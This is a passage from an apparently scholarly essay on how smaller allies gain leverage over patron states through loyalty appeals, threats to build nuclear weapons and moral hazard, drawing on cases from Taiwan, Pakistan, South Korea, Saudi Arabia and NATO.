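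### Taiwan and Pakistan

Spindel tested the theory on American arms sales to two allies whose main adversaries Washington was courting. She used the US National Archives and presidential libraries to trace each client's complaints through internal American memos to the decisions that followed. If loyalty coercion was at work, the records should show officials who did not want to send weapons but sent them to protect their country's reputation.

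Taiwan had a strong record of loyalty. It was firmly anticommunist and had offered its bases for the Vietnam War. After Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, Taiwanese officials told the American embassy that Washington's actions were incompatible with alliance and friendship. In a 1974 letter to President Gerald Ford, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo described Taiwan's friendship with the United States as an example to America's other allies in Asia and the Pacific.

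Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan, although officials knew the sales were complicating their approach to China. In December 1972 it let Taiwan build the F-5E fighter, which Taiwan had been requesting for a year and a half. New sales in 1976 included missiles and helicopters, and annual arms sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980. A State Department memo of November 1976 predicted that Beijing would see new transfers as a sign of American insensitivity. Kissinger said that "the US does not need Taiwan," but he worried about how a sudden reversal would affect other friendly countries.

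These records are good evidence that American officials saw their commitments as linked, but weaker evidence that Taiwan's complaints changed their decisions. Spindel explains the 1972 fighter decision partly by Kissinger's advice to Ford that abandoning "yet another ally" would be unacceptable, but Ford did not become president until August 1974. She also describes "Vice Premier Teng" as a Taiwanese leader when quoting his remark to Kissinger in October 1975 that European visitors were questioning American reliability. Teng was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, the vice premier of mainland China, whom Kissinger met in Beijing that month. American officials might have worried about Japan and Western Europe without prompting from Taipei.

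The weapons did not save the alliance, either. Washington broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended the defense treaty. Congress then promised Taiwan continued defensive arms in the Taiwan Relations Act, so Taiwan's supporters in Congress may explain some of what Spindel attributes to loyalty.

Pakistan tried similar arguments with less success. In October 1955 Ayub Khan, the army chief and later president, told an American official that the king of Saudi Arabia had warned him not to trust the Americans, and that the leaders of Iran, Iraq and Lebanon had doubts too. Washington took some notice, and a telegram the next month expressed concern about the effect on other Middle Eastern countries. But the planes and tanks that Pakistan received in 1958 had been scheduled before Ayub complained.

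Ayub then undermined his claim to loyalty by threatening to turn to China. Pakistan signed trade, border and aviation agreements with Beijing in 1963 and criticized the American war in Vietnam. After Pakistan fought India in 1965, Washington stopped supplying it with arms. The case suggests that two of a client's best threats can conflict, because a government that keeps hinting it may leave cannot easily present itself as a betrayed friend. Saudi Arabia may be an exception. Spindel notes that it negotiated for Russian air defenses while blaming American mistreatment, and she thinks the combination gave it more leverage.

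Comparing two cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but it cannot isolate loyalty as the cause. Pakistan had just fought a war, while Taiwan was asking for weapons to defend itself. Most of Taiwan's appeals also came as the United States was leaving Vietnam or after Saigon had fallen, when Washington was unusually worried about seeming to desert its allies. The results also differed less than the labels "success" and "failure" suggest, since Pakistan received the advanced F-104 fighter in 1961 after asking for it seven times in two years.

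### Doubts about reputation

Since the 1990s several scholars have argued that governments rarely predict each other's behavior from past conduct. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer's version, based on a finding from psychology, holds that observers attribute behavior they like to circumstances and behavior they dislike to character. An adversary is pleased when the United States backs down, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not expect another. An ally is pleased when the United States fights for another ally, but it also attributes this to circumstances, so it feels no safer. Simón (2021), in *Article Review 1063*, quotes Mercer's conclusion that fighting to impress adversaries is "unnecessary" and fighting to impress allies is "unwise".

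Mercer's theory leaves clients one useful argument. Allies dislike seeing a patron desert someone, so they may blame the desertion on the patron's character, although Mercer did not think they would always expect the patron to do it again.

Press examined the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler, and found that German leaders judged each new threat by the military balance. They believed British and French threats while the balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it favored Germany. If broken commitments destroyed credibility, the retreats themselves should have led German leaders to take later threats less seriously. Ted Hopf's research on the Cold War addresses the domino theory more directly. He found that Soviet leaders did not use American behavior in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

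### A statistical reply

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think these scholars were wrong to look for the effects of reputation in crises that had already begun. By then, leaders have used an opponent's record to estimate how much it cares, and they talk about its interests without mentioning the record. The record should matter more when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. Argentina's leaders, for example, expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982, partly because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. A study of only the weeks after the invasion would miss that reasoning.

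To test this, they used data on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and they reduced the weight of that event by a tenth each year until it reached zero after a decade.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This estimate accounts for how many disputes the country usually got into, along with its power, alliances and other characteristics. The increase was still about 60 percent without challenges from the government it had yielded to, so other governments seem to have drawn conclusions too. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more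 likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. A country's past behavior still affected its risk of being challenged after its leader changed.

The effect was much narrower than domino reasoning requires. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge the next year, but yielding over other issues had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges. Disputes between any two countries are also rare, so even double the usual chance of one is small.

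The study measures resolve against adversaries, whereas a client warns its patron about loyalty to allies. Refusing an ally some aircraft is very different from yielding to an enemy's threat. In War on the Rocks, however, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that uphold their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. A patron therefore has reason to fear breaking a treaty, but less reason to fear refusing a request that a client describes as a test of friendship.

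### Allies that welcome a refusal

Henry agrees that allies watch how a patron treats its other allies, but he argues that they look for reliability rather than loyalty. A reliable patron, in his sense, shares their priorities and will neither abandon them nor drag them into a war. A patron that indulges a reckless client may therefore look less reliable to its other allies.

He tested this on the first crisis over Chiang's islands, using American and Australian archives. Of the seven other allies he studied, five (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan) were more afraid that the United States would fight than that it would retreat. British foreign secretary Anthony Eden said that not one percent of his people would support a war over the islands. The American ambassador in Tokyo predicted that if Washington let the islands fall, the Japanese would probably respond with relief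 or even praise. Dulles kept telling the British that a further retreat would alarm Japan.

Washington kept its January 1955 promise to defend Quemoy private largely because the British opposed a public one. The allies whose alarm was supposed to help Chiang had therefore weakened his guarantee.

South Korea and the Philippines wanted the United States to stand firm on Quemoy and Matsu. South Korea hoped for a wider war that would let it attack the North. The Philippine government feared the effects of a retreat. An adviser to its president told American diplomats that leaving the islands would mean a retreat in all of Asia, and Dulles believed almost exactly the same thing.

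In the fighter-jet example, each of the seven allies added 1 to the patron's expected loss. If five of them would instead become 2 percentage points less likely to leave after a refusal, R falls from 7 to 2 − 5 = −3. The total expected loss from refusing is then 2, so a patron that asked its allies what they thought would not give up 10 to avoid it.

Henry acknowledges that one crisis cannot establish a general rule. Simón adds that the theory explains little about how allies judge a patron in peacetime, and that the treaty's ambiguity about the islands makes the crisis a doubtful test of how one alliance affects another. He also points out that an ally may tolerate a patron's unreliable behavior in a distant region as long as the patron keeps enough forces for the ally's own region. Henry saw a more recent parallel in the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US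 House of Representatives. Some Americans had argued that canceling the trip would damage American credibility, but he wrote in Asia Times that neighboring countries mostly saw the visit as a needless escalation.

Henry's and Spindel's arguments are compatible if the reaction of the patron's other allies depends on what the client demands. Those allies had much more to fear from a war over Quemoy in 1955 than from the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan twenty years later. A client that asks for something dangerous therefore cannot easily claim that its patron's other allies support it.

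### American allies in 2025 and 2026

If a patron's leader does not care about a reputation for loyalty, R is close to zero and complaints of mistreatment should achieve little. Germany's experience in 2020 fits this prediction. President Donald Trump announced that he would withdraw 12,000 troops from Germany, and the German ambassador replied that the country was a steadfast ally and the third-largest contributor to NATO's budget. Trump did not relent. Joe Biden froze the withdrawal in February 2021, soon after taking office. Spindel credits Germany's complaints for the freeze, but Biden already valued the alliance and might have stopped the withdrawal anyway.

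After returning to office in 2025, Trump suspended aid to Ukraine and treated America's closest allies much more harshly. O'Brien notes in *America needs its allies* that Trump called NATO's mutual defense clause open to interpretation, talked of annexing Greenland and made Britain and the European Union accept unequal tariff terms. Trump boasted that NATO's leaders "do whatever I want."

In June 2026 the Trump administration reduced its military support for NATO. Mark Rutte, the alliance's secretary-general, played down the effect while NATO's top commander made backup plans, as ABC News reported in *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (2026). Rutte did not accuse Washington of betrayal. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticized the allies in Brussels and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps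 News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026).

European governments feared that the review would remove up to 25,000 of roughly 80,000 troops. By mid-November they expected to lose about 5,000, though Trump had not yet decided. Citing people familiar with the discussions, The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the change to the allies' increased defense spending and the Pentagon's realization of how heavily it relied on European bases and airspace for its war against Iran. Countries bordering Russia had also offered to pay some of the costs of American troops, and the plan was to strengthen forces there while making most of the cuts in Germany.

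Higher spending is better described as compliance than as reverse leverage, because Washington had demanded it. The bases gave the allies real leverage because the United States needed them that month. Wes Streeting, the British defense secretary, said the Americans were looking at the question "nakedly through the lens of US interest". None of this depended on the allies' record of loyalty, and Trump was angry with them for not helping in the war.

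Congress may have mattered as much as anything the allies did. In 2025 it barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe without consulting allies and analyzing the risks. A cut of 5,000 would bring the force to about that level.

Trump's indifference removes the allies' leverage over him, but the United States may still have something to lose. O'Brien argues that the United States could hardly deter China without its Asian allies, and points out that Japan and South Korea are the world's second- and third-largest shipbuilders while American shipbuilding has withered. If he is right, Trump is underestimating what the United States would lose, which is the opposite of the mistake Dulles made in 1955.

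## Threatening to build nuclear weapons

A client that no longer trusts its patron's promises can look for another protector or try to defend itself. Nuclear weapons may let a small country deter a much larger one, so a client can seek concessions by suggesting that it might build them.

A client might gain from carrying out a threat to build nuclear weapons. A government that changes sides only exchanges one patron for another, and one that collapses loses power, but a government with nuclear weapons could end up safer and more independent. Its patron therefore has less reason to dismiss the threat as self-destructive. The patron also has to worry that nuclear weapons will spread to countries that have nothing to do with the original quarrel.

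Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. The hardest part of building one is producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at a bomb's core. The technology that enriches uranium to about 5 percent for power stations can also enrich it to 90 percent for weapons. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so a client can openly acquire much of what it would need for a bomb.

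### Why patrons object

In *Playing With Proliferation* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Tristan Volpe explains why the United States objects to allies building nuclear weapons. One reason is fear of entrapment. Kennedy's officials worried that a nuclear-armed West Germany would push harder for reunification and drag the United States into a crisis with Moscow. An ally with a small arsenal may also feel pressure to use it early in a war, before the enemy can destroy it. Finally, an ally's bomb may lead other countries to want their own.

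*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike, partly to preserve its own freedom of action. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) doubts that the policy was so consistent. The Ford administration, for example, did not press Japan as hard as it could have, and stopping South Korea's program may have been a by-product of Washington's wish for stability while it courted China. Eisenhower thought that West Germany's potential to build a bomb helped restrain the Soviet Union. A client therefore cannot assume that every American president will try equally hard to stop it from building a bomb.

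### Why more capability can mean less leverage

Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a client has trouble making its nuclear threat and its promise of restraint credible at the same time. Each step toward a weapon makes the threat more believable but the promise less so.

Suppose the client's bomb would cost the patron 100, and the client offers to forgo it in return for a defense package that would cost the patron 20. The package is worth 100 times the amount by which it lowers the chance of a bomb. These invented numbers show how that value might change as the program advances:

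| What the client has | Chance of a bomb if refused | Chance of a bomb if satisfied | Most the patron would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research reactor and some plans | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 |
| A new reprocessing plant | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Plutonium for several bombs | 0.70 | 0.55 | 15 |

The patron agrees to the package only when the client has the new plant, because a client with just a research reactor is unlikely to succeed in building a bomb, and one with a plutonium stockpile might take the package and build the bomb anyway.

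The client with the stockpile could make its promise more believable by giving up the plutonium and admitting inspectors. If the chance of a bomb after a deal then fell to 0.2, the patron would pay up to 50. But the client would have to give up years of work and overcome opposition from the scientists and officers who run the program, so it might demand more than the patron would pay.

Volpe finds that a country is in the best bargaining position when it first becomes able to produce fissile material. By then the patron can no longer stop the program just by blocking imports, but the client can still freeze it without giving up much.

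The evidence about clients covers only part of this range. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. The evidence that too much capability weakens a bargaining position comes from North Korea and Iran, which were American adversaries. Washington might trust an ally's promise more readily.

Pakistan's case suggests that a patron should not always offer aid to stop an ally from building nuclear weapons. In 1979 State Department officials thought Pakistan might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return. Pakistan received extensive American aid in the 1980s and developed the bomb anyway, although Washington gave the aid mainly in return for help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

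### West Germany and Japan in the 1960s

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. But by 1963 its nuclear industry was developing the ability to reprocess plutonium, which would soon have yielded enough for a small arsenal. The government in Bonn wanted to share control of NATO's nuclear forces, and Volpe believes it used the civilian program over the next three years to strengthen an implicit threat to build nuclear weapons. Washington refused but gave Bonn a permanent seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies exchange information and coordinate plans.

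Washington also made threats. In 1963, after Bonn signed a friendship treaty with France, the Kennedy administration warned that American troops might leave Europe. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that protecting a client may not be enough to keep it from seeking the bomb, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon it. By 1969, West Germany's leverage had won it a voice in planning but no control over the weapons. That November, it signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

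Japan obtained more. By 1965 American officials had concluded that its leaders were unlikely to build a bomb soon, but worried that this could change if the alliance weakened or China became more threatening. Japanese leaders encouraged the worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open. Japan joined the NPT only after Washington had agreed to stronger security commitments and the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Local opposition to American rule also gave Washington reason to return the island, so the nuclear hints explain only part of Japan's success.

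### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea's weapons program followed an American troop withdrawal. President Park Chung-hee had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight in Vietnam and expected this to keep American troops in South Korea. But in 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions by June 1971, reducing the force from 61,000 to 40,000. Park asked for a five-year delay and for help modernizing his army. Nixon promised to seek more military aid from Congress but went ahead with the withdrawal. In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

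That month Park established the first of the agencies that would study whether to develop nuclear weapons. A secret program called Project 890 began in earnest in 1972. By 1974 South Korea had contracted a French company to design a reprocessing plant and was seeking a Canadian reactor suited to making plutonium, but it still could not produce fissile material.

Between 1974 and 1976 Washington pressed foreign suppliers to withdraw, held up financing for a South Korean power reactor, and warned Park that he was endangering the security relationship. In June 1975 Park told American columnists that South Korea would have to develop its own weapons if the United States took away its nuclear umbrella, the promise to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. But South Korea had ratified the NPT that spring, and in January 1976 it cancelled the French plant. Volpe considers this a failed attempt at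 leverage, because the United States could stop the program by cutting off imports.

Park probably did not start the program mainly to bargain. He kept it secret, and Lanoszka notes that Park's demands softened soon after he began setting up the new agencies. By November 1970 Park had stopped seeking diplomatic assurances about American troops. If he had wanted to trade the program for such assurances, he would have had reason to press harder. Lanoszka sees the program as a response to the fear of abandonment, though he acknowledges that direct evidence for the connection is lacking.

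The fear returned when Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 after promising to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent a weapons program by offering South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was dismayed because South Korea already had that protection and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Lanoszka argues that allies judge such guarantees mainly by the conventional troops behind them.

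Carter abandoned the withdrawal. He faced opposition in Congress and new estimates that North Korea's army was larger than Washington had thought, so concern about a South Korean bomb was at most one of his reasons. South Korea continued to violate international nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

### Taiwan's hidden program

Taiwan's program is harder to interpret as bargaining. Chiang Kai-shek's government began it after China's first nuclear test in 1964, hid its purpose and attached no public demand to it. In 1976 and 1977 Washington threatened to end the nuclear cooperation that Taiwan's power industry depended on. Taiwan promised not to reprocess plutonium and dismantled its reprocessing laboratory, but got no new American defense commitment in return.

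In the late 1980s Taiwan secretly resumed work on facilities for producing fissile material. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the center of the program.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American action against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s helped deter other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Lanoszka objects that Washington acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have received a clear warning. Taiwan also resumed its nuclear weapons work after promising to stop.

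### When a threat to leave stops a program

Lanoszka points out a problem with Gerzhoy's argument. If fear of abandonment makes allies want nuclear weapons, a threat to abandon them should make them want the weapons more.

The client's decision may depend on whether it believes giving up the program will keep its patron. Suppose a bomb would eventually benefit the client by 30 but take five years to build, and facing its enemy alone during those years would harm it by 50. If the patron will stay only on the condition that the program ends, the client does better to end it. But if the client expects the patron to leave anyway, it expects to suffer that harm whether or not it builds the bomb, and the bomb would at least offer some protection later.

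The patron's threat to leave therefore works best when the client needs the patron and trusts it to stay if the client shows restraint. Agnew's remark about removing every American soldier made that trust harder to maintain in South Korea. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure is more promising, because withholding a reactor loan does not weaken the client's defenses.

### Clients that never made the threat

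Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of the 14 NATO members other than the United States had considered it by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact. These figures do not show how often the threat works, because some of these governments never used their interest as leverage and others, including Britain and France, built the weapons.

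Stopping short of a bomb is not evidence of bargaining either. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, acknowledges that a government may stop because it fears penalties, wants to keep its patron's protection, needs more time to build up its capacity, or is undecided. It may also want only reactor fuel.

Nuclear latency may sometimes influence a patron without leaving much evidence. For example, a patron may bear the expense of keeping troops abroad so that an ally never considers building the bomb, even though the ally has made no threat. Lanoszka concludes that preventing interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it later, which gives patrons good reason to act early. Studies of open bargaining would miss this influence, but they may also overstate the value of threats if they leave out clients that made them and got nothing.

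### South Korea since 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons, but said it would rely on American protection for now. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes the declaration as an exchange of assurances. South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build the bomb, and the United States agreed to create a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear issues regularly. Like West Germany in the 1960s, South Korea gained consultation but not control, and some in Seoul saw the result as a consolation prize.

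Seoul also wants American consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It failed to get advance consent when the two countries renegotiated their civil nuclear agreement in 2015 (Kim, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, 2026). President Trump has been more accommodating. In late 2025 he approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines (AFP, *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans*, 2025), and a joint statement that November supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing. But the wider agreement included $350 billion in South Korean investment in the United States, so fear of a South Korean bomb may not have been what persuaded him.

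A year later, much of this was still a promise. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that South Korea had not secured the American fuel or cooperation it needed.

Public support for nuclear weapons makes a South Korean threat to build them more believable. Victor Cha and Kristi Govella wrote in Foreign Affairs in May 2026 that polls showed support as high as 75 to 80 percent. But this support could also make Washington doubt a promise not to build them. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations, according to *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026).

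### Saudi Arabia's enrichment deal

Saudi Arabia has won a possible route to uranium enrichment, although it cannot yet produce fissile material. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018, and again in September 2023, that his country would get a bomb if Iran did. In 2023 he was also seeking an American defense pact as part of negotiations over relations with Israel. Talks on nuclear cooperation had repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access.

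In July 2026 the two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that requires neither. The Arms Control Association (2026) says they could agree to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5 percent, but another study could raise the limit to 20 percent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington.

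Trump then said that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries have recognized Israel, though the agreement's text does not mention this condition. In early December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the incoming Democratic Congress could still obstruct it (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Washington had not yet agreed to an enrichment plant. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) cites a report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study recommended against it.

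Saudi Arabia's threat to build a bomb probably contributed little to this deal. In 2024 Volpe found the threat not credible and attributed the country's bargaining power to its oil, its arms purchases, its possible move toward China or Russia, and American hopes for a Saudi agreement with Israel. An enrichment plant could make a future nuclear threat much more effective, especially if Saudi Arabia gained control of the technology. The plant would also make it harder for Washington to refuse South Korea.

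### The European debate

European discussions have focused more on finding another nuclear protector than on building new national arsenals. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection, and French president Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on it. Germany already has a commercial enrichment plant, but Merz did not threaten to use it for weapons. *Germany's Nuclear Education*, by Volpe and Kühn, describes an earlier German debate that involved only a few members of the elite.

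Poland made a more direct request of Washington. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland should explore opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some American nuclear weapons there. Vice President JD Vance said he would be shocked if Trump supported the idea.

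## Whether protection makes clients reckless

Patrons often promise protection to keep clients from building nuclear weapons or finding another protector. But a client that expects help in a war may be more willing to risk one. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the harm. For example, a driver whose insurer pays for repairs has less reason to drive carefully. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favors military restraint, warns that protected allies can become "reckless drivers" in the same way.

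Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay point out in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that some old treaties were as exact as insurance policies. In 1656 France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery if anyone attacked it, and Brandenburg promised 2,400 men and 600 horses in return. But unlike an insurer, which can refuse to pay for a crash the driver caused on purpose, a patron may have to help a client that started a war, because the client's defeat would hurt the patron too.

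### How a guarantee changes the client's choice

Suppose a client and its neighbor both want a piece of territory worth 100. Alone, the client has a 0.4 chance of winning a war over it and would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to it. If a patron guarantees support, the client's chance of winning rises to 0.7 and its losses fall to 5, so war is worth 70 − 5 = 65. The neighbor would lose 20 by fighting, with or without the guarantee.

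| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the client | 20 | 65 |
| Value of war to the neighbor | 40 | 10 |
| Least the client would accept | 20 | 65 |
| Most the neighbor would give up | 60 | 90 |

If the neighbor offers territory worth 50, the client accepts the offer when it has no guarantee from its patron and rejects it when it has one. In deciding, the client does not consider the patron's losses in the war.

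The client's higher demand does not have to cause a war. A neighbor that believes the guarantee would rather give up as much as 90 than fight, so the two can still settle somewhere between 65 and 90. They may fight if they disagree about what the patron will do. If the neighbor expects the patron to stay out, it will give up no more than 60, but the client will accept no less than 65, so they fight.

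### When one concession invites the next

A client also learns from how its patron responds to pressure. Suppose it thinks the patron is equally likely to be soft, and always give way, or firm, and give way one time in five. A demand then has a 0.6 chance of success. If the patron gives way once, the client should raise its estimate that the patron is soft from one half to five sixths, and the next demand's chance of success rises to about 0.87. Suppose also that the client gains 10 if a demand succeeds and loses 30 if the patron refuses and punishes it. The first concession then changes the expected result of making a demand from a loss of 6 to a gain of almost 5.

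In some Cold War cases, clients became bolder after their patrons gave way. Syngman Rhee raised his demands in June 1953 after American envoys had put their offers in writing. Ngo Dinh Nhu counted on past American tolerance when he raided the pagodas in 1963. But a concession can also use up a client's leverage, as the Berlin Wall did for Walter Ulbricht. The statistics on countries that yield and then face new challenges cover disputes between enemies, so the evidence that concessions embolden clients comes from individual cases.

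### Firm, conditional and vague promises

Moral hazard should depend on what the patron has promised. In *Constructing International Security*, the political scientist Brett Benson sorts 259 deterrent alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 into three groups. In 74, including the Soviet Union's 1948 pact with Romania against Germany, the members promised to defend each other unconditionally. Another 139 were conditional and applied only if an outsider started the conflict. The other 46, including the 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan, were deliberately vague and left each government free to decide whether to fight.

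A vague promise makes the client bear more of the risk. If the client in the example thinks the patron will fight only half the time, war is worth about 42 to it, and it accepts the offer of 50. A neighbor with the same belief would still give up as much as 75 to avoid a war, so the promise keeps much of its deterrent value. Benson thinks this explains why Eisenhower would not clearly commit to defending Chiang Kai-shek's offshore islands, where it would have been hard to tell who had started a fight.

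Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, tested how different alliance commitments affect whether one country starts a militarized dispute with another by threatening, displaying or using force. He looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1816 to 2000. The most dangerous commitments were unconditional promises to help an ally change the status quo, such as the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy. A government with such a promise was about three and a half times as likely to start a dispute with the alliance's target as one with no alliance, though its chance of doing so in a given year was only 2.2 percent. These promises made up about a tenth of the commitments he studied.

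Only conditional defensive commitments clearly discouraged attacks. They made outsiders 18 percent less likely to start a dispute. When a great power gave one to a smaller country, the chance of a violent attack on that country fell by 39 percent. Unconditional commitments went with a 25 percent higher chance of an outsider starting a dispute, and vague ones had no clear effect. These figures describe how adversaries treat protected countries, so they do not show whether the protected countries became reckless.

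Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, directly tested whether protection makes countries reckless. They expected this moral hazard mainly in revisionist countries, those that had publicly said they wanted to change another country's territory, government or policy. Revisionist countries with an ally's unconditional promise to defend them started disputes in 109 of 159 cases, or 69 percent, compared with 49 percent of cases for those without one.

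Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences such as shared borders, relative power and other alliances. The predicted chance that a revisionist country would start a dispute was 32.1 percent with no alliance, 32.2 percent with a conditional promise and 32.5 percent with an unconditional one. A difference of 0.4 percentage points is very small, although the researchers call the moral hazard effect "dramatic". Being revisionist mattered far more, since the predicted chance for other countries was about 0.3 percent. But that comparison may be inflated, because revisionist countries started a dispute in half of the years they were classified as revisionist. This suggests that the measure partly records the disputes it is supposed to predict.

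### Clients that gain without a war

Counting disputes can miss moral hazard if the client's adversary gives in. Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, studied crises between 1950 and 2000 involving countries under a nuclear umbrella. They found no evidence that the umbrella made war or lower-level fighting between the two sides more likely. Protected countries did get more policy concessions from their opponents, which apparently preferred giving something up to fighting. This fits the territorial example in the case where the neighbor believes the guarantee.

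Whether this is a problem depends on the patron's goals. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that a more aggressive ally can be useful, because an enemy that expects the ally to fight back may never start a crisis, which spares the patron a war. But a patron trying to improve relations with the enemy may not want its client to extract concessions, even peacefully. Mehta (2023), in *The Patron's Dilemma*, finds the same tension in nuclear guarantees, where whatever makes them work also raises the risk of moral hazard.

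Protection can also make it easier for clients to quarrel with each other. Kelly (2014), in *My expanded Lowy post on moral hazard in US alliances*, argues that American protection relieved the outside threats that would otherwise have pushed Japan to reconcile with South Korea, and Greece with Turkey. These governments wanted the United States to take their side against another of its allies, but they weren't trying to drag it into a war.

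### How often allies have drawn in the United States

In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments caused American involvement. The United States had more than 60 treaty allies over those 65 years, but he found only five possible cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995-96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these cases, the United States had other reasons to act, or it limited its support. He also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or failed to honor a commitment.

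Beckley blames most American overreach on "self-entrapment", a term he takes from the political scientist Richard Betts. It means that American leaders define their interests too broadly, exaggerate threats and underestimate the costs of intervening. In many of the wars he studied, American officials were the ones persuading reluctant allies to fight.

A count of conflicts gives a small crisis the same weight as a large war. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner calling Vietnam "a pretty big exception". Choosing which conflicts to count also takes judgment. The list leaves out the 1958 Quemoy crisis, even though the US Navy escorted Chiang's supply ships.

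Tongfi Kim's 2011 article *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* explains why Beckley might find so few cases. Kim argues that governments foresee the danger and limit what they promise. Treaties usually don't cover a war that the client provokes, so the patron can stay out without breaking its word. Entanglement is more common because a patron may have to fight for an ally that is attacked without provocation.

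### Why rare entrapment is hard to interpret

If patrons take precautions against recklessness, the rarity of reckless clients does not show that protection is harmless. Peh and colleagues note that stronger allies usually worry more about entrapment than about abandonment. Patrons therefore have good reason to choose safe clients, write escape clauses into treaties and restrain clients before a crisis.

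Suppose a guarantee makes any client 50 percent more likely to start a dispute. A cautious client's yearly chance rises from 2 to 3 percent, and a reckless client's from 10 to 15 percent. If patrons protect only cautious clients, a researcher will find that protected countries start disputes in 3 percent of years and unprotected ones in 10 percent. Guarantees will seem to make countries more peaceful, even though each one made a client more likely to start a dispute.

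Protection can also appear to make clients more reckless than it does, because governments may sign their firmest promises when war already looks likely, as Britain did with Poland a week before Germany invaded in 1939. In a University of Chicago thesis covering 1960 to 2000, Huang found that countries with more backup alliances had about a 23 percent higher yearly risk of a dispute, provided at least one of those treaties involved close cooperation. But long-standing rivalries accounted for 88 percent of this effect, as countries had sought extra allies where relations were already bad.

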